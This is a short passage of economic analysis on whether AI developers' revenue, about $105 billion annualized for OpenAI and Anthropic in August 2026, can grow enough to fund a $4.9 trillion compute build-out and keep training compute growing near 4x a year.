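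OpenAI and Anthropic had combined annualized revenue of $105 billion in August 2026. To cover the whole $4.9 trillion themselves, they would have to increase revenue about 2.6x a year for four years. Their revenue grew faster than that in 2025, by 4.6x, and other companies would share the cost. But $4.9 trillion is more than 4% of current world output, and there is no evidence yet that customers will pay that much for AI. Developers can probably keep training compute growing at close to 4x a year through about 2028 by taking a larger share of the world's chips. Continuing at that rate into the 2030s would require AI to become one of the world's largest industries within a few years.
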